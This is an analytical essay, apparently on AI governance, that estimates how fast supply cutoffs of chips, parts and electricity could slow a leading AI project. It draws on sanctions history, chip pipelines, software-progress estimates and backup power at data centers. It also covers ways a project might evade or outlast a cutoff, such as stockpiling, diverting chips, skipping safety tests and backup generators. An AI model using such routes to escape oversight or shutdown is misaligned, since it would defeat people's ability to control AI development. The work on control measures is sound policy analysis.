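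Suppose that in the 18-month takeoff, a supplier government notices the danger after three months and takes a week to decide. If coordinating with the other suppliers takes two more weeks, the project's effective compute has grown about 2.4-fold by the time they act together. If coordination takes 15 months, they act a little more than 18 months after the start. The ten doublings take about 19 months, so the takeoff is almost complete by then, and the project still has all the chips it bought in the meantime.

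## How long did past sanctions and embargoes take to hurt?

After suppliers began acting together, past cutoffs took anywhere from a day to years to constrain their targets, and some never caused a serious shortage.

### Sanctions last for years, but shortages can come sooner

The Global Sanctions Database, the largest record of such measures, lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 in its fourth release (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). The average sanction lasts about five and a half years (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026, *From Imposition to Lifting*), but many end quickly and a few last for decades. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Economic Sanctions* that completed sanctions from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, and those from the 2010s only 2.7 years. The 2010s average is bound to rise because it excludes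 sanctions that are still running.

The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%. Two of the researchers behind the database cautioned that such judgments are partly subjective.

We can't use these durations to estimate how long a cutoff takes to bind, because they run until the sanctions end, whether because the target gave in or the senders gave up. A cutoff of an AI project works as soon as the project runs short, even if its leaders don't change their minds. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, many economists expected sanctions to do so much damage that Saddam Hussein would withdraw within a year, while many political scientists thought he would accept the damage and stay. Felbermayr and colleagues write that by 2022 almost all scholars agreed that sanctions would hurt Russia's economy but that Russia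 would stay in Ukraine anyway.

Kwon and colleagues estimate that a complete trade ban removes about 58% of the trade between the countries involved, with a margin of error from 19% to 78%. Some trade may survive because governments grant waivers or don't enforce the ban. The effect seems stronger after five years than at the start. But the data are annual and combine all goods, so they might not show a factory running out of one crucial part in May and reopening in June. To find out how soon a shortage starts, we have to look at individual cases.

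| Cutoff | Start | Stock at the start | First clear effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil to Japan | August 1, 1941 | About 22 months of use | Army minister urges fuel saving, September 12 | 6 weeks |
| Advanced chips to Huawei | September 15, 2020 | Varied by type of chip | Revenue falls in the last quarter of 2020 | Under 4 months |
| Russia's foreign reserves | February 28, 2022 | About half the reserves remained usable | Ruble plunges | Same day |
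| Car parts to Russia | Late February to March 2022 | Low | Car output 97% lower in May than a year before | About 3 months |
| European purchases of Russian seaborne crude oil | December 5, 2022 | Does not apply | State oil and gas revenue 46% lower in January | Under 2 months |
| Chinese rare-earth magnets | April 4, 2025 | Probably a few weeks | Ford closes a plant for a week in May | 4 to 8 weeks |
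| Helium from Qatar | March 2, 2026 | Several months at Korean chipmakers | No known chip plant closures by November 6 | Over 8 months so far |

### Japan's oil, 1941

The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops advanced into southern Indochina, the US froze Japan's assets. On August 1, President Roosevelt stopped exports of motor and aviation fuel. His order still allowed other petroleum products in prewar quantities, according to a newspaper report from the time, United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil*. But Japan got none, because American officials never released the frozen money to pay for them. The Dutch government in exile joined the embargo, which closed off the nearest alternative, the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

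Japan had prepared for this. CIMSEC, an American center for naval research, puts its stockpile at about 54 million barrels, of which 29 million were for the navy. The country used a little over 32 million barrels a year and made three million itself from synthetic fuel, so the stockpile had to cover about 29 million:

54 ÷ (32 − 3) ≈ 1.9 years, or about 22 months

At that rate the oil would have lasted until about June 1943, but the government began saving fuel much earlier. On September 12, 1941, the army minister told students to economize because of the embargo, according to an address held by the Japanese archive JACAR.

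War would use up the oil faster. If it raised consumption by half, the same stock would last about 14 months. Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* recounts the navy's warning that it expected to be unable to support Japan's forces in the Pacific by late 1942 or early 1943, which falls between these two figures.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, four months into the embargo. If it had been using oil at the peacetime rate, it still had about four fifths of its stockpile. Its leaders attacked before the shortage came because each month of waiting left them less fuel for a war. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* describes military planners who believed they had to capture new supplies by the end of the year.

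The embargo limited how long Japan could wait to act, but it was not the only cause of the attack. Talks about buying more oil from the Dutch East Indies had failed on June 17. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) quotes the historian David Van Reybrouck's account of a July 2 meeting in Tokyo, attended by Emperor Hirohito, where participants concluded that Japan needed the colony's oil even if that meant war with the United States.

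A supply cutoff can therefore provoke its target long before weakening it. An AI project that expected to run out of chips might put all its resources into one last training run, or skip safety tests that would slow it down. Governments that rely on a cutoff taking a long time to have an effect, so that they can keep up pressure during negotiations, would have to plan for these reactions.

### Huawei's sixteen months of warning

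In May 2019, the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to listed firms without a license. Huawei lost access to Google's version of Android for new phones and replaced it with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. It kept getting its most important chips, which it designed itself and TSMC made in Taiwan, where the listing at first had little effect.

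Huawei used the time to stock up, and the value of its inventories rose by about 70% in 2019. In May 2020, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that TSMC and others made to Huawei's designs, but allowed deliveries of chips already in production until mid-September. TSMC stopped deliveries 16 months after the listing and four months after the United States announced the new rule.

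The cutoff slowed Huawei within four months but never stopped it. Revenue still grew by about 4% in 2020, but it was falling by the last quarter, and in 2021 it dropped by 29%. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which it sold because it could no longer get enough parts for it. The phone business suffered most, since each new generation of phones needs the latest processors. Huawei's network equipment uses far fewer chips per dollar of sales, so its stockpiled chips lasted longer there.

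Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, 35 months after its last deliveries from TSMC. The phone's main processor was a 7-nanometer chip from a replacement supplier, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how SMIC had reached that generation in 2022 with older printing machines. SMIC used multi-patterning, which prints a complex pattern in several simpler exposures.

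Some products are harder to replace than others. HarmonyOS could build on open-source software, but the design software for advanced chips rests on decades of industrial experience, and CSIS expects China to have much more trouble replacing it. Stockpiles also help more with some inputs than others, and the cutoff will start to hurt the project when the first essential item runs out, however much it has of everything else.

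### Russia's finances, factories and oil

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The ruble plunged on February 28, and the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20%, the same day. Currency markets can react to a shortage before it exists, because traders sell as soon as they expect one. But Russia limited how much money could leave the country and kept earning from oil and gas exports, and by June the ruble was stronger than before the invasion.

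Russian factories made only about 3,700 cars in May 2022, 97% fewer than in May 2021. This was partly because foreign carmakers had left, but even AvtoVAZ, the maker of Ladas, had to stop for lack of imported parts. It restarted in June with a simplified car that had no airbags or antilock brakes. Airlines held out much longer, keeping most of their Western jets flying for years with parts taken from grounded aircraft or imported through third countries.

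Oil revenue fell last. High prices raised the Russian state's income from oil and gas by more than a quarter in 2022. That income was 46% lower in January 2023 than a year earlier, and 24% lower for 2023 as a whole, before recovering in 2024. The drop came almost a year after the invasion, but governments spent most of that year deciding on and coordinating the measures. The European Union banned seaborne Russian crude oil only on December 5, 2022, when it and the other G7 members also capped the price at which their shipping companies and insurers would handle it. Revenue fell less than two months after these measures took effect.

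Russia adapted mainly by trading with countries that had not imposed sanctions. Yalcin and colleagues find that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by only about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese sanctions the smallest. Trading with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia. The researchers think these gains may have offset the losses, though they urge caution because their estimates are relative and wartime trade data are unreliable. An AI project with access to a large country outside the coalition might get similar help, except with inputs that no country outside the coalition makes, such as ASML's machines.

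### Magnets for car factories, 2025

On April 4, 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets containing them. The rule took effect at once. China has more than 90% of the world's capacity for processing rare-earth magnets, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Carmakers use these magnets in the small motors that move seats, windshield wipers and other parts.

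Shepardson's *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments* reported that China's magnet exports halved in April and that licenses were slow to come because applications could run to hundreds of pages. On May 9, a trade group whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen warned the US government about the supply. CGTN's *Carmakers warn rare-earth shortage from China could halt production* (2025) reported that car executives feared closures within weeks.

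Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month. Suzuki stopped making its Swift model and expected a partial restart on June 13, according to AutoTechInsight's *Suzuki halts production of Swift models*. Several European suppliers shut down production lines. In mid-June, Fortune (2025) quoted Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, calling the supply "hand-to-mouth" and saying China was approving applications one at a time.

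Wood Mackenzie reports that American magnet imports fell by 58%. If Ford's supply fell by the same share on April 4 and the plant stopped six weeks later, the company had started with only about three and a half weeks' worth of magnets, including those already at sea. This is a guess, because Ford's actual share of the remaining imports isn't public.

China still shipped about half the usual amount, and the stoppages were short. A complete cutoff would have left the same factories with less time, but it would also have given their governments a stronger reason to retaliate.

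### The helium shortage that missed the chipmakers

In 2026, chip factories lost a large part of their helium supply. They blow helium over the back of silicon wafers to keep the wafers at an even temperature during etching, and no practical substitute exists. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium until March 2, when Iranian drone attacks stopped production. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz then blocked shipments. South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, had been getting almost 65% of its helium from Qatar.

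Consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that an outage of more than about two weeks would cause trouble for gas distributors, Tom's Hardware reported. On March 21, Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that Kornbluth expected the real shortage to come a few weeks later, once the last containers filled before the war had reached Asia. Helium can stay in such containers for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and starts to escape.

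Helium prices doubled, but chip production continued. In late June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that the expected crunch had not happened. In November, Qatar's supply was still cut off, but a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, reported that one of its three helium suppliers was limiting its purchases.

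Stockpiles helped first. Deccan Herald reports that a government official told Reuters South Korea had enough to last through June. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that the government had secured about four months' worth. Underground caverns elsewhere held more than the chip industry uses in a year.

The stocks then lasted long enough for the chipmakers to find other suppliers. Wang (2026) found from customs data that by July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

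Chipmakers could also outbid almost everyone else, because helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a doubled price hardly mattered to them. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, and without Qatar the world still had about 70% of its usual supply, nearly three times what chipmakers needed.

A coalition that withheld an input from one AI project could take away this last advantage, because the suppliers would refuse to sell at any price. The project would have to find someone willing to break the ban, which would not be hard if the coalition controlled only a third of the supply, as Qatar did with helium.

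### Stock divided by use

The calculation for Japan's oil works for any input that a project uses up:

time until shortage = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly deliveries that still arrive)

The stock includes goods already on their way. The deliveries include goods from smugglers, from suppliers outside the coalition and from the project's own production. If deliveries match monthly use, there will be no shortage.

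Suppose an AI data center replaces 1,000 power-supply units a month and has 6,000 in its warehouse. A complete and unexpected cutoff would leave it short after six months. If smugglers brought in 400 units a month, the data center would draw only 600 a month from its stock, which would then last ten months. The next two rows of the table add repairs, which reduce the need for new units by a fifth, and then a six-month warning, during which the project orders twice as many units as it uses.

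| Situation | Stock | Monthly use | Monthly deliveries | Time until shortage | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, unexpected cutoff | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| With smuggling | 6,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 10 months | 5-fold |
| With smuggling and repairs | 6,000 | 800 | 400 | 15 months | 11-fold |
| With smuggling, repairs and six months' warning | 12,000 | 800 | 400 | 30 months | About 130-fold |

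The last column assumes that the project's time horizon on software tasks keeps doubling every 4.3 months until the shortage. If the cutoff began when the 18-month takeoff described earlier did, the first three shortages would also come before the takeoff ended, and the last would come about a year after it ended.

The 400 smuggled units are close to the 42% of trade that Kwon and colleagues estimate survives an average complete trade ban. Each additional smuggled unit delays the shortage by more than the one before. In the last row, raising deliveries from 400 to 600 units would double the time until shortage to 60 months, and raising them to 800 would prevent the shortage.

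Often, though, a substitute source delivers nothing for months and then replaces most of what the target lost. The harm then depends on whether the target's stock lasts until the new source is ready. South Korea's helium stock lasted about as long as the switch to American suppliers took. Huawei's stock of phone processors ran out during the 35 months before SMIC could replace them, and the company lost much of its phone business before the replacements arrived.

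Running an AI chip doesn't use it up, so monthly use in the formula depends on whether the project is trying to grow. If it is only trying to keep operating, monthly use is the number of chips that fail. If it is trying to grow, monthly use also includes every chip it would have added.

### Why some targets last weeks and others years

Carmakers keep few parts in stock because inventory ties up money, so factories order parts to arrive shortly before they need them. Ford's finance chief, Sherry House, described the system as "highly organised", with orders going out many weeks ahead (Mining Weekly, *China's rare earth export curbs hit the auto industry worldwide*). When deliveries stop, one missing magnet can hold up an entire car, and there is no time to find and approve a different part.

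Japan and Huawei had reason to expect a cutoff and paid to prepare for one. The United States ended its trade treaty with Japan in January 1940, a year and a half before the oil embargo, and Japan stockpiled oil at considerable cost to its strained economy. Huawei's warning was the 2019 listing. The United States, by contrast, had sold off its national helium reserve by 2024. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the Energy Department declared helium a critical material only in October 2026. In the meantime, private storage and other suppliers protected chipmakers.

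A leading AI project would probably be more like Huawei than Ford. Its government and investors have watched years of disputes over chip exports, and a few extra months' worth of spare parts costs little compared with the data center they keep running.

Coalitions often warn their target by negotiating in public. If suppliers negotiate for six months and the project meanwhile buys twice what it uses, the cutoff starts six months later and then takes at least six months longer to constrain the project. ASML's sales to China surged in 2023 while the Dutch controls were still pending, though ASML attributed the surge mainly to older orders. Stockpiling requires suppliers to have enough to sell, so it is much easier with power supplies than with the newest AI chips, which other buyers want just as badly.

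## How long could an AI project keep advancing on the chips it already has?

An AI project that loses its chip suppliers keeps the chips it has, and they can do about as much work next month as they did this month. Its computing power eventually stops growing, but its AI keeps running and may keep improving through better software. By contrast, Japan's navy burned oil every day, so each day of the 1941 embargo brought a shortage closer.

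### Chips on their way

An AI project's computing power keeps growing after a cutoff begins, because some of its new chips are still in factories, in transit or waiting for installation.

| Where the chips are when the cutoff starts | Time until they run | Who can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| In fabrication | About 7 to 12 months | The government of the country that makes them, or the United States under its foreign direct product rule |
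| Sold, but in transit or in server assembly | 6 weeks to 6 months | Governments along the route |
| Delivered to the data center | A few weeks to 3 months, longer without power | The host government or the data center's owner |
| Installed | Already running | The host government or the data center's owner |

Fabrication alone takes about half a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that production of Amazon's Trainium3 chip was due to start in early 2026, ahead of a large rise in output in the second half of the year. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2022 that a new process would enter mass production in the second half of that year but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because wafers take so long to finish.

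A cutoff can allow or block delivery of these half-finished chips. When the United States cut off Huawei, it gave TSMC another four months to deliver chips already in production.

A ban on exports of chipmaking machines would take much longer to reduce the supply of chips, because TSMC could keep using the machines it has. It could also make more AI chips on them by making fewer phone chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips account for just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026. If TSMC used the rest for AI too, those lines would produce about two thirds more AI chips.

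After a chipmaker sells its chips, somebody still has to build them into servers and install them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this takes between six weeks and six months, with a middle estimate of three months, and notes that detailed evidence is lacking. The cloud company CoreWeave used to need about three months to get delivered chips into paid use, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But in early 2025, overheating server racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 chips for months.

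Companies normally schedule chips to arrive at the end of a data center's construction, since idle chips earn nothing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. It warns that chips could end up in warehouses if a site's power is late. A project that feared a cutoff might deliberately stockpile chips this way.

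Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, about 69% of the AI chips Google owned were running, and 74% of Meta's. If deliveries had stopped then, installing the chips they already had would have let Google increase its running stock by about 45% and Meta by about 35%. Epoch based these shares on assumed installation times, not a count of chips. Its estimate for Google ranges from 55%, which would allow an increase of 82%, to 88%, which would allow 14%.

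The project's stock of running chips therefore keeps growing for six weeks to six months after suppliers stop selling finished chips. If suppliers still deliver everything already in production, it could grow for about a year.

### How fast installed chips fail

If chips failed at 9% a year, the rough rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, half of a project's chips would still work after about seven years. Companies usually replace chips and servers sooner, every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

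A project that can't buy new chips could move working ones from broken servers into others, as Russian airlines did with parts from grounded jets. Power supplies, cooling pumps and network switches also fail, and a cutoff that included them could leave good chips idle. In the earlier example, the data center ran short of power-supply units after six to 30 months, long before most of its chips would have failed.

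### A worked illustration

Suppose that a project's hardware computing power doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year, and that its software efficiency triples every year. Its effective compute is the product of the two:

4 × 3 = 12-fold growth a year, or one doubling every 3.3 months

Now suppose that new chips stop arriving and 9% of the old ones fail each year, while software improves as before:

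0.91 × 3 ≈ 2.7-fold growth a year, or one doubling every 8.3 months

The cutoff slows the project to about two fifths of its former pace. After a year, it has less than a quarter of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. It still reaches a 12-fold increase, but takes about 30 months instead of 12.

The failure rate has little effect on this result. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, the doubling time would be 9.5 months instead of 8.3. If a third failed, which is roughly what a three-year lifespan implies, the doubling time would be a year, so software would still improve faster than the hardware wore out.

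### Current figures

The assumption about hardware fits the largest AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

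The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. In August 2026 Nvidia said it expected to grow by about 70% the following year, limited by supply rather than demand (NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)). A project can keep quadrupling only by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year. If its hardware instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as total AI computing capacity did over the past year, its effective compute would double about every four months before a cutoff, and the cutoff would take away less of its growth.

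A project that relied on AI agents to do its research would lose more than raw computing power if it couldn't get new chips. New chips also have better memory and faster connections to each other, which help in running agents. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Estimates of software progress vary much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates between four- and eightfold from two families of Meta's Llama models, but one of its intervals runs from no improvement to tenfold. If hardware still quadruples before the cutoff, the illustration changes as follows.

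| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Doubling time before the cutoff | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.6 months | 27 months |
| 2.5-fold | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 10-fold | 2.3 months | 3.8 months |

A cutoff nearly stops the project if the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold, is right. If the highest estimate, tenfold, is right, the project's effective compute still doubles faster without new chips than the time horizon on software tasks has been doubling with them. The tenfold estimate covers every kind of software improvement, while the 1.5-fold estimate covers only the first stage of training for small models, so the true figure for a leading project is probably between them.

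### Do better algorithms need more chips?

All these calculations assume that software keeps improving at the same rate after the chips stop coming. Companies measured their past progress while their computing power was growing several-fold a year, and they used much of that power for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model.

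Part of the case that software progress would slow down comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested past improvements on models of different sizes. Together, the improvements it tested reduced the compute needed for very small models by a factor of about eight. The paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold when it includes improvements that become more valuable at larger scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer that current language models use accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale).

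If future improvements work the same way, a project with a fixed stock of chips will invent algorithms that it can't fully use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute available for training. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until T grows, even if the algorithms improve.

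They also give a reason to doubt that the formula applies to a cutoff. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. A project that knew its computing power was fixed would look for improvements that work with the computing power it has. Nobody knows how many of those exist, because the leading companies have had little reason to look for them.

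### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

A project without new chips could still add researchers, human or artificial. They might choose experiments more carefully or use tests on small models to predict how ideas would work on large ones. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back research however much labor there is.

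Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got two opposite answers:

- When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute.
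- When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then be useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because each calculation became cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which research compute was nine times training compute, though the two may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the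 years, the second result could be badly wrong.

The second version is also less severe for a cut-off project than it first appears. Without new chips, the project can't train much larger models, so its experiments stop needing more compute. It can keep running about as many of them as before, minus the few it loses to failed chips, so its research effort stops growing but doesn't collapse.

Small experiments could get around the limit if their results carried over to large models. If researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. But the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a team that had tested the past decade's ideas only on tiny models would have missed most of their value. To rely on small experiments, AI systems doing the research would have to be better than people at predicting which ideas improve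 with scale.

### Research on a fixed stock of chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models almost exactly the situation of a cut-off project, in which AI improves its own software while computing power and human staff stay constant. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough that the tasks only people can do don't hold up the rest. The work AI does per chip must also grow fast enough, because otherwise the same number of AI workers would be spread over more and more tasks.

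Tadepalli estimates how many times each quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration requires both estimates to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for work per chip (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of the inputs.

Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability. The figure is close to Forethought's rough estimate of 50%, but most of the uncertainty comes from one poorly measured number, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Progress accelerates in none of the cases where that rate is in the lowest fifth of its values, and in 85% of the cases where it is in the highest fifth. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which a cutoff would cause.

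On Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the one before. Software would then improve at a nearly constant rate on a fixed stock of chips, as the illustration assumes, unless a shortage of experiments slowed it down.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI was not yet good enough at research for progress to accelerate by itself. They estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with a model about 16 points above the one available in early 2025, a compounded gain of 9% per point. That figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be increasing.

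METR's later finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before supports the view that AI helps a great deal. It is weaker evidence about how fast a project would advance after a cutoff, because Anthropic was adding chips rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing power grew almost sixfold during 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million.

### How the answer changes the illustration

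We can now replace the assumption of steady software progress with each of these possibilities. If research effort stopped growing, software would still improve, but more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year. On those figures, their model implies that with constant effort, efficiency grows in a straight line:

software efficiency after t years = 1 + 1.1 × t

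The 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, so the line starts at the old rate of progress. Efficiency is then about 2.1 times its starting level after one year, instead of three times, and 3.2 times after two years, instead of nine.

For the case where AI speeds up the research, we use the central estimate from the 18-month takeoff, in which each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. All the cutoff cases include the 9% yearly loss of chips.

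| Growth in effective compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 12-fold | 144-fold | About 1,700-fold |
| Cutoff, and AI speeds up software research | 2.8-fold | 11-fold | 62-fold |
| Cutoff, and software keeps tripling | 2.7-fold | 7.5-fold | 20-fold |
| Cutoff, and research effort stays constant | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Cutoff, and software stops improving | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

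The dispute over experiments matters little if governments want to gain one year, because the project roughly doubles or triples its effective compute in that time in all three middle cases. Over three years, the dispute makes a 20-fold difference.

With constant research effort, effective compute would keep rising for almost ten years but never reach five times its starting level. It would stop rising when the yearly loss from failed chips exceeded the yearly gain from software. A lasting chip cutoff could therefore hold a project below almost any dangerous threshold that isn't already close, unless AI can replace experiments, in which case the cutoff would only delay the project from reaching it.

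The table also assumes that AI has not yet sped up the project's research when the cutoff begins. If AI had already doubled the pace of software progress, as METR's findings might suggest, and each doubling of effective compute then took 11% less time than the last, effective compute would grow almost 12-fold in the first year, as fast as the original project grew with new chips.

The shutdown plan from If Anyone Builds It therefore includes inspecting existing data centers and restricting research on algorithms, as well as stopping new chips.

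### Moving chips from customers to research

A project that can't buy more chips can move the ones serving its customers to research. About half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and development, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, and most of the rest ran its products. Moving everything to research would have doubled OpenAI's research compute, an increase that would otherwise have taken six months of new chips at its usual rate of growth. Anthropic already spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so it would have gained less from the same move.

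Companies with other large businesses could go further by reassigning those businesses' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running AI chips at the end of 2025 (range 32% to 67%). The rest served cloud customers and products such as advertising. Giving them all to DeepMind would have roughly doubled its compute, before DeepMind diverted any compute from serving its own users.

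OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to reassign some of the chips that serve their customers, because Microsoft, Amazon or Google operate those chips for their own clients. Money is another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and a project that gave up its customers would still have to pay the rent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's computing bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. Investors might cover the loss of such income for a while, and a government could do so for much longer.

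A cutoff may prompt a company to move chips from serving customers to research. While it can buy more chips, it can expand its research and its products together. After a cutoff, it can give research more chips only by taking them from its products. If its leaders believe they are close to a breakthrough, they have a strong reason to drop customers. A company that mainly wants profits might instead move chips from research to products, because a chip shortage would also let it charge customers more. Governments should therefore expect a shift to research more from a national project than from an ordinary business, and they might not notice it from outside.

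The project could also increase the share of its research compute that goes to final training runs. If that share is only 10%, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, pausing all experiments would allow a single run up to ten times as large. This works only once, and software research would slow during the run, but it may be enough for a project that needs just one more model.

Finally, a project could take over other people's chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* points out that most of the world's AI computing power still belongs to others or serves other purposes, and five companies own 71% of it. To quadruple its fleet again in 2026 using only existing chips, OpenAI would have needed about seven million H100-equivalents, roughly half of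 what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. A company could hardly outbid so many other users, but the US government could order them to hand over their chips. A Chinese project would have far less to take over, because Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Reallocating chips to research delays the slowdown that a cutoff causes. Suppose the project in the illustration has three months' worth of chips on the way and immediately moves the half of its existing chips that serves customers to research. Its research compute then stays above the path it was on before the cutoff for about eight and a half months. If installation takes between six weeks and six months, this period is seven to 12 months.

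If the project doesn't move chips from serving customers to research, its research starts to slow as soon as the last chips delivered are running. A cutoff of finished chips therefore starts to slow research after six weeks to a year. The delay is about half a year longer if suppliers deliver the chips already in production, and longer still if the project takes over other companies' chips. In the fastest takeoff considered earlier, which lasts less than four months, a project that moved its customers' chips to research would finish before the shortage slowed it.

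## Is cutting electricity faster?

Unlike a chip embargo, a power cut stops a project's installed chips at once, because a processor needs constant current to run and loses its working memory without it. Power stations generate electricity as customers use it, so a data center has no large stock to draw on. If the grid connection fails, the chips can keep running only on batteries, generators or an on-site power plant.

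A power cut stops an AI without destroying it. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are stored on drives that keep their data without power, and training runs save their progress regularly. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. A government would therefore have to keep the power off for as long as it wanted the AI stopped.

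*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, points out two drawbacks of cutting the power. The cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done to other people's computers.

### Minutes on batteries, days on diesel

When a data center loses grid power, batteries take over immediately. They last only minutes, but diesel generators usually start within a minute and can then run for days. Operators install this equipment to protect their customers from blackouts, so Power Magazine notes that a working switch to backup power counts as "a clean success" inside the building.

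Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, have switched to backup power en masse several times. In July 2024, 60 did so at about the same time, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 40 did so in February 2025. Those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

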